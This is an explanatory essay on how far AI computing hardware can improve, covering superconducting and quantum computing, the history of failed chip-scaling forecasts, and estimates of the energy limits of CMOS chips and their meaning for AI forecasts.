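A superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. One quantum can therefore stand for 1 and none for 0. In *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic*, a talk from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Johnson (2025) gives clock rates above 100 GHz for this single-flux-quantum logic.

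Each pulse releases roughly the critical current times Φ₀, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Designers can lower the current only to some tens of microamperes before thermal noise causes too many errors.

### Adiabatic superconducting circuits

The adiabatic quantum flux parametron avoids these abrupt pulses. Its bit behaves like the particle in two wells used to explain Landauer's limit. An alternating current slowly reshapes the wells, and a small input signal determines which well the bit settles in. As in other adiabatic circuits, slower operation wastes less energy.

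*Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) cites a measurement of 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch at 5 GHz, or 180 kT at 4 K. *Microwave-multiplexed qubit controller using adiabatic superconductor logic* (2023) lists among its references a 2019 report of an 8-bit adder that lost only 24 kT per junction. In *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic*, Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa (2019) report simulated switching energies below 1 kT for basic gates. Erasing information can take more energy. In *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) simulated an operation that merges two of four possible states and found that it needed 53.6 kT on average, about 150 times Landauer's limit for that operation.

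The table adds the energy for cooling, first with a perfect refrigerator and then with one that uses 1,000 watts per watt of heat.

| Event | At the chip (joules) | With perfect cooling | With 1,000 watts per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching 1 micrometer of CMOS wire at 0.7 volts | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | – | – |
| One single-flux-quantum pulse | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Adiabatic cell at 5 GHz | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
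| Adiabatic adder, per junction | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

When realistic cooling is included, a single-flux-quantum pulse takes more energy than switching a micrometer of ordinary wire, but the adder's junctions still take almost 40 times less energy than the wire. The comparison is rough because a superconducting gate needs several junctions and most CMOS gates drive more than a micrometer of wire.

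The 1,000-watt figure follows from Johnson's comparison with 5 nm CMOS, in which cooling reduces the advantage of adiabatic adders and multipliers from about 100,000-fold to 100-fold. Johnson's figure for CMOS energy use looks too high. Johnson gives 0.04 picojoules for a 4-bit multiplication, whereas Nvidia's 5 nm test chip used about 0.02 picojoules for a 4-bit multiplication and addition together, though with half its inputs set to zero. Other estimates of the superconducting advantage are much higher, such as the 10-million-fold advantage that *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) cites for some algorithms, even after refrigeration.

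Superconductors have their largest advantage in communication. A pulse can travel along a superconducting wire with almost no loss, and Johnson puts the energy at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit. Including cooling, that is 0.0001 picojoules, compared with 0.25 for a centimeter of ordinary on-chip wire. The saving applies only while the data stays in the cold circuits. The signals are a few millivolts, so they must be amplified before room-temperature electronics can use them, and *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reports that cooling and support electronics use far more energy than the junctions.

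Large refrigerators waste less power per watt of heat removed than small ones, which favors large superconducting systems. *Superconducting digital technology revolutionizes AI and machine learning*, published by All About Industries, reports imec modeling in which a superconducting system becomes more efficient than a conventional one somewhere between ten and hundreds of petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). That scale would suit a data center but not a phone.

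### Low density and too little cold memory

Superconducting circuits take up far more space than CMOS. imec reached 3.8 million junctions per square centimeter in 2026, or 38,000 per square millimeter, according to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*. A 5 nm chip fits about 170 million transistors per square millimeter.

Junctions can shrink, but each needs roughly one inductor, and a junction with a lower critical current needs a larger inductance. A typical 5-picohenry inductor takes about 25 micrometers of niobium wire. Niobium nitride has about 20 times the inductance per micrometer, so the same inductor would take little more than 1 micrometer. Johnson considers 100 million junctions per square centimeter achievable with niobium nitride inductors and smaller junctions.

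Another problem is that a circuit can trap flux quanta from stray magnetic fields as it cools, and the trapped flux disturbs nearby logic. The Earth's field puts about 2.4 million flux quanta through each square centimeter, so the circuits need heavy magnetic shielding. Designers also cut holes in the metal to hold trapped flux away from the logic. But dense circuits need many closely spaced metal layers, and Johnson reports that such layers can strongly increase trapping outside the holes.

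Memory is an even larger obstacle for AI. imec's densest superconducting memory cell measures 1.86 square micrometers, 89 times the area of an SRAM cell. Storing a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take about a square meter of these cells, or 15 full wafers. Researchers are still proposing new kinds of cold memory at the level of single devices, as in *JFS-CryoMem* (2026).

### imec's design study

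*A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) models a machine that works around the memory problem by keeping ordinary DRAM at 77 K. Copper wires on a glass bridge connect the DRAM to 64 processors at 4 K. In the model, this machine trains language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 Nvidia H100s and runs them 9 to 11 times as fast.

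Those speedups assume that each processor can read memory at 16 TB/s. The baseline design provides 0.47 TB/s, a seventh of what an H100 has. For a model with 405 billion weights, the researchers found that a task that took 0.52 seconds at 32 TB/s took 8.8 seconds at 0.5 TB/s. At its baseline bandwidth, the machine would probably be no faster than the GPUs. Kundu and colleagues say the link can be widened, but even the baseline figure may be too high, because they list 20,000 wires toward the cold side at 1 gigabit per second each, which comes to 2.5 TB/s rather than the 20 TB/s they state.

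The processor looks optimistic as well. Its 400,000 arithmetic units need about 8,000 junctions each, or 3.2 billion in total. At the study's assumed density of 4 million junctions per square millimeter, its 144-square-millimeter die would hold only 576 million. At the density imec demonstrated in 2026, it would hold 5.5 million, enough for about 680 units. The design also assumes 16 metal layers, while imec has demonstrated three and plans to reach seven by 2030.

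The study leaves power consumption to later work. imec has elsewhere described a shoebox-sized system that would perform 20 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits on 500 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *Tech giant you've probably never heard of*. The system, which exists only as a design, would achieve 40 trillion FLOP/J, or 16 times the efficiency of Nvidia's B200.

### Superconducting AI companies in 2026

The American startup Snowcap Compute expects its chips to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, even counting the power used for cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). The company planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later. eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing* gives the example of a 48-watt system replacing a 1,200-watt GPU. If removing each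 watt of heat took 1,000 watts of cooling power, the chip in that system could release only 0.048 watts. Snowcap hopes to use more efficient refrigeration from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum.

Another startup, Great Sky, announced a partnership with imec on December 1, 2026, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. Great Sky's analog neural networks communicate using single photons. imec has invested in the company, and the partners first aim to build a proof-of-concept chip.

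Superconducting logic is closer to being useful for tasks that need little memory or whose data already comes from cryogenic hardware, such as controlling quantum computers and processing signals from antenna arrays.

### Why quantum computers do not speed up matrix arithmetic

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits gives only n bits, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers.

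Multiplying a vector by a stored N×N matrix offers no such opportunity. An ordinary computer needs N² multiplications, and a quantum computer would first have to load the N² weights. Reading out all N results would then take many runs, because each measurement destroys the quantum state.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) estimated this limit for a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits, each able to do one operation every 10 microseconds. Under their assumptions, each error-corrected qubit requires nearly 2,000 physical qubits, so the machine would need about 19 million physical qubits. If every error-corrected qubit loads one bit per operation, the machine takes in 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 gigabits per second for an Nvidia A100.

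At that rate, loading the 70-billion-weight model would take more than nine minutes, and a simple implementation would have to reload it for every token. The arithmetic would take even longer, about 77 days per token, because the machine could do only 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second.

### Why a quadratic speedup is too small

Many proposed uses of quantum computers rely on Grover's algorithm or similar methods, which give a quadratic speedup. Where a classical computer has to evaluate some function N² times, a quantum computer needs only N evaluations. If one operation takes time tc on the classical machine and tq on the quantum one, the quantum computer wins only when

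N > tq/tc

For 16-bit arithmetic, Hoefler and colleagues compare their machine with a special-purpose chip the size of the A100, which makes this ratio about 5 × 10¹⁰. Even if each evaluation were a single multiplication, the quantum computer would need about two months to overtake the chip. The table shows how much arithmetic each evaluation could contain if the crossover had to come within a million seconds (about 12 days).

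| Quantum speedup | Evaluations needed to break even | 16-bit operations allowed per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.2 |
| Cubic | 230,000 | 45,800 |
| Quartic | 3,700 | 2.8 million |

These estimates favor the quantum computer because they count only its multiplications and compare it with just one classical chip. The main exception is a function whose steps must run one after another, which leaves most of a classical chip's parallel hardware idle. Even then, a quadratic speedup would allow only several thousand operations per evaluation of the function. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that many current proposals for quantum machine learning, including ways to speed up training, will not help in the foreseeable future.

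Larger speedups can disappear for other reasons. Some quantum algorithms solve systems of linear equations exponentially faster, but the gain vanishes if the machine has to load the matrix from memory or output the full solution. Classical algorithms also improve. In 2018, Ewin Tang found a classical method for making recommendations that removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum one.

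### Quantum hardware in 2026 and its best use for AI

Current quantum hardware is far less capable than the machine assumed in that analysis. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) notes that recent experiments claimed to show a quantum advantage used only a few thousand operations, on tasks whose results nobody could verify with a classical computer. It predicts that early practical uses, such as certified random numbers and specific physics simulations, will require 10⁶ to 10⁹ operations, and that broad usefulness will require 10⁹ to 10¹². Generating one token with the 70-billion-weight model would take about 10¹³ operations, if each multiplication takes 200, as Hoefler and colleagues assume. Researchers also don't yet agree on how to build quantum computers, and Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) describes several competing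 technologies.

Quantum computers would most plausibly help AI by producing training data that ordinary computers cannot calculate accurately. A molecule's description and the answer, such as its energy, are both small, so a quantum computer's slow input and output hardly matter. Quantum algorithms can also be exponentially faster at simulating quantum systems. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives strong theoretical support for a quantum advantage in a related task, finding states that a quantum system reaches as it cools. A neural network running on ordinary chips could learn from such results and then make fast predictions about other molecules or materials.

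Chemists already combine quantum and classical computers. *Structural Conditions for Distributed Quantum Advantage* (2026) cites work from 2026 on proteins bound to drug-like molecules, with more than 12,000 atoms in total. Classical computers can do most of the work in such hybrid calculations, so the number of atoms is a poor measure of the quantum computer's contribution. The value of the results as training data would also depend on how quickly they could be produced. If each accurate energy calculation took a day, one machine would need about 27 years to produce 10,000 training examples.

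## How much improvement is left, and how good were past forecasts?

Superconducting and quantum computers are years away from running large AI models, so progress over the next decade depends mainly on how much further ordinary CMOS chips can improve. Engineers have predicted an end to that improvement since the 1970s, and several of the dates they gave have passed.

### Limits that moved

The best-documented failures concern lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces the forecasts for machines that print with visible or ultraviolet light. The finest line such a machine can print is

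line width = k × wavelength / NA

where NA is the numerical aperture and k depends on the lens and on the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In 1977, experts put k at 1, the shortest usable wavelength at 0.24 micrometers and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. That gives a limit of 1.44 micrometers, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light.

The aperture limit came from the need to keep the image in focus. A wider aperture prints finer lines, but the image stays sharp only over a depth of 0.5 × wavelength / NA². At the time, chipmakers needed a depth three times the line width, which limited the aperture to 0.167. They later learned to work with a depth equal to the line width, which allows an aperture of 0.5 and lines of 0.48 micrometers. Nikon and Canon built the larger lenses, and better coatings and process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

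By 1994 the supposed limit was 0.2 micrometers, which chipmakers would have reached in three or four years at the pace of the time. That forecast also failed. Engineers later put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35 and let 193-nanometer light print lines less than 40 nanometers wide. The formula was correct, but the experts had mistaken the industry's practice at the time for a physical limit.

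Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometers, though he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". He was wrong about the optics but correctly predicted that cost would increasingly determine the pace of progress. A piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years.

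Moore also described one of his own forecasts that was too optimistic. In 1975 he expected the number of components per chip to keep doubling every year until about 1980, because he knew that Intel was developing a new type of dense memory chip. But stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the chips' data, Intel never sold them, and growth slowed immediately.

### The roadmap that ended in 2021

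In July 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap that became widely known as the end of Moore's law. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that by 2021 shrinking transistors would no longer be economical. The forecast concerned only the length of the gate, which SemiWiki reported would level off near 10 nanometers. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) added that density would probably keep rising, because manufacturers could stack transistors vertically.

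The roadmap was partly right. The distance between gates has almost stopped shrinking, and the cost of a transistor may have stopped falling at N2. But logic density kept rising after 2021, mostly because chipmakers made standard cells shorter. The increase did not require stacked transistors, which imec does not plan to introduce until 2033.

### A forecast of continued scaling

The blogger Veedrac took the opposite side in 2021, arguing that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reviews that argument and reports that the densest chips on sale had gained only about 35% in density since Apple's M1 processor of 2020. Veedrac blames much of the shortfall on SRAM and admits underestimating how seriously SRAM scaling would stall. DRAM improved slowly, but did better than Veedrac had expected. There has been little news of most of the new memory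 technologies that might have replaced DRAM.

The official roadmap slipped too. Its current version, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), moved its date for wires 8 nanometers wide from 2028 to 2033. The IRDS attributes part of the delay to better cell designs and packaging, which reduce the need for finer wires. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay means scaling has stalled or engineers keep finding easier ways to improve chips.

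The review also covers a 2021 forecast by Jacob Cannell, who made the estimates of brain efficiency described earlier. He gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Veedrac was more pessimistic. The AI model Claude, which Veedrac asked for an estimate, put the gain so far at about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and projected roughly 8-fold by 2028. That projection looks slightly high, since 2.9-fold every four years would compound to about 6-fold over the seven years to the end of 2028.

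The tenfold gain in operations per joule has already happened if lower-precision operations count. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip in 2021, performs about 7.8 × 10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule, while the B200 performs about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, 13 times as many. At a fixed precision, a tenfold gain by 2028 looks unlikely.

### Is Moore's law dead?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang still says that Moore's law is dead, but imec's roadmap runs to 2041. Huang's argument in 2022 was about the price of chips, while the roadmap describes their area. Both can be right, because transistors can get smaller without getting cheaper.

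The old pace has ended by either measure, since imec's figures imply a doubling only every seven years. The number of transistors per product has still doubled about every two years, but Nvidia's largest GPU of 2024 needed two large dies to maintain that rate. Moore's 1965 paper was about the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component, so Huang's use of "Moore's law" is the closest to the original.

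### The energy limit of CMOS

For AI, energy per operation matters more than density. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how far it can fall in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They give the energy of one 4-bit operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the heat from N transistors that each release energy Q when they switch. The second is the energy needed to charge N wires of length L to a voltage V, where C is the capacitance per unit length. The last column of the table gives the values that the 2022 IRDS implies for about 2037.

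| Parameter | Range | IRDS value |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | – |
| Switches and wires per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| Capacitance, C | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q starts at about ten times Landauer's limit because a signal must stand out from thermal noise. The paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is the value of kT alone. The correct figure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This error does not affect the result, since the range for Q comes from other studies.

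A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation, so N is at least 30. The upper bound allows for control circuits and for transistors that switch more often. This overhead seems realistic given Nvidia's H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can perform per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

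Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that drew random values for each parameter, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for unknown correlations among them. The geometric mean of the simulated limits was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the 4-bit limit, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which divides the limit by 16 and leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the range as 50- to 1,000-fold.

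Most of this room for improvement depends on wires and voltages that no roadmap includes. With the IRDS values and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only 24 times the B200's efficiency. According to the paper, wire capacitance stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022, and better insulators could reduce it at most about fourfold. A 0.1-volt supply is also hard to use because, at room temperature, it can change a transistor's current at most 46-fold.

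The formula also leaves out the energy used to access memory. At the limit, an operation would take 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so reading a 4-bit weight from today's HBM would take as much energy as 65,000 such operations.

### The remaining factor for a 2026 accelerator

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator performs about 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That is 2.2 to 2.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Sharma gives a lower figure for training, 1.8 × 10¹³. The table divides the limit from Ho and colleagues by each chip's efficiency, under two assumptions about how the limit changes with precision.

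| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Factor left if energy grows with the square of the bits | Factor left if energy grows in proportion to the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 | 840 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹² | 120 | 470 |
| B200, 8-bit | 5 × 10¹² | 240 | 470 |
| B200, 4-bit | 10¹³ | 470 | 470 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, training | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 260 | 260 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, with sparsity | 2.2–2.8 × 10¹³ | 170–220 | 170–220 |

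Under the square rule, the B200 is 120 times below its limit at 16 bits and 470 times below it at 4 bits. The gap grows because the limit rises 16-fold from 16 bits to 4, while the B200's efficiency rises only fourfold. The rule describes a multiplier, and a whole chip gains less from using fewer bits. The last row makes Rubin look closer to the limit than it is, because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

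Sharma finds that Rubin is no more efficient per chip than the B200, but this depends on a B200 figure of 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule with sparsity. The B200 performs 20,000 trillion operations per second at about 1,000 watts, which is only about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule and would make Rubin 1.1 to 1.4 times as efficient.

### Converting Landauer's limit into operations

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adopts the 200-fold figure for present technology, about two orders of magnitude, and estimates a total of about six orders of magnitude for hardware that approaches Landauer's limit. At that limit, one joule can erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per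 joule, roughly 3 million times the 10¹³ that Forethought assumes for today's hardware.

This conversion assumes ideal erasure and almost no intermediate results. The table relaxes those assumptions one at a time. It uses a signal energy of 58 kT, which gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵. It also uses 1,200 switches per 8-bit operation, four times the middle value for 4 bits.

| Energy of one 8-bit operation | Operations per joule | Compared with a B200 at 8 bits |
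|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at kT ln 2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7,000,000× |
| 10 signals of 58 kT, all lost as heat | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 80,000× |
| 1,200 signals of 58 kT, all lost as heat | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 700× |
| CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues, square rule | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 240× |

The need for reliable signals accounts for a factor of about 80 between the top and bottom rows, and the number of switches in a real multiplier accounts for another factor of 120. Wires and the spread in the simulation account for the remaining factor of three. Getting near the top row would require most of the methods of reversible computing.

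### Why one paper finds a gap of 10¹⁹

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) arrive at a far larger number in *Photons = Tokens*. They assume a token contains 12 bits of information, so its minimum energy at Landauer's limit is 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Generating one takes about 1.8 joules in practice, 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much. Any other plausible number of bits would change this ratio by less than a factor of five.

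This minimum covers only the output. Litowitz and colleagues note that a model performs about 10¹² operations to produce a token. At 10 erasures each, those operations need at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about 6 × 10⁷. The other 12 orders of magnitude come from the arithmetic inside the model. Only almost perfectly reversible chips could remove them, though a better algorithm might need less arithmetic.

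### Limits on speed and price

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates that the 32-bit speed of GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The H100 already reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The estimate comes from a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, in which process size and the number of cores explain nearly all the growth in speed. In the model, both trends continue until transistors reach a minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometers, and cores reach a minimum number of transistors.

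The model's weak point is its use of process size, which is just the name of the node. imec's A5 and A3 nodes are named for sizes below 0.7 nanometers, but their gates are still about 40 nanometers apart. We therefore cannot use a physical limit of 0.7 nanometers to determine when progress from node to node must end. The model also excludes the matrix units that do most AI arithmetic.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines had the price of computation falling about a millionfold from its 2020 level, through better transistors, specialization and cheaper production, and then leveling off. The energy limit makes that hard to reach. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At full speed it would perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per dollar. Even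 if chips were free and worked at the CMOS limit, a dollar of electricity at the same price would power only about 10²² such operations, a 2,000-fold improvement. Counting 4-bit operations instead raises that to 35,000-fold. A millionfold fall in price would need much cheaper electricity or a different kind of hardware.

| Estimate | Metric | Baseline | Scope and exclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
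| Cotra, 2020 | Price of computation | 2020 | Includes specialization and cheaper production | About 1,000,000× |
| Veedrac, 2021 | Transistor density | 2021 chips | Upper end needs stacked circuits | 20–100× |
| Epoch AI | 32-bit speed per GPU | GPUs of 2006–2021 | Excludes matrix units and stacked dies | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Ho and colleagues | 16-bit operations per joule | H100 | Excludes off-chip memory and reversible, analog and optical hardware | 207× (50–1,000×) |
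| Same limit, recalculated | Operations per joule | B200 | Same exclusions; depends on precision | 120–470× |
| Forethought | 8-bit operations per joule | 10¹³ | Ideal erasure; excludes wires, memory and noise | About 3,000,000× |
| Litowitz and colleagues | Energy per token | 1.8 J | Counts only the bits in the output | 5 × 10¹⁹× |

### Why the headroom matters for AI forecasts

Some forecasters expect AI systems to speed up the research that produces better AI, including chip design. Physical limits would eventually stop this feedback loop, so the remaining room for improvement helps determine how far it could go. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude and that chip production could grow by about five using energy captured on Earth. Adding six for improvements in chip technology gives a total of about 23. If chips improved only by the two orders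 of magnitude possible with present technology, the total would be about 19. The software estimate is much less certain, with a range of 9 to 15 for training efficiency alone, and this uncertainty affects the total more than the choice of hardware limit does.

If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years, hardware would reach the estimated limit, a 207-fold gain over the H100 (released in 2022), in about 2042. Raising or lowering that estimate by one standard deviation moves the date six years later or earlier. Faster chip research would mean reaching the limit sooner.

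The delays between chips described earlier would limit the largest training runs before energy efficiency does. They would stop a three-month run at around 2 × 10³¹ operations. In its summary, Epoch AI calculates that a year of the world's primary energy, used at the estimated limit of CMOS efficiency, would be enough for about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations.
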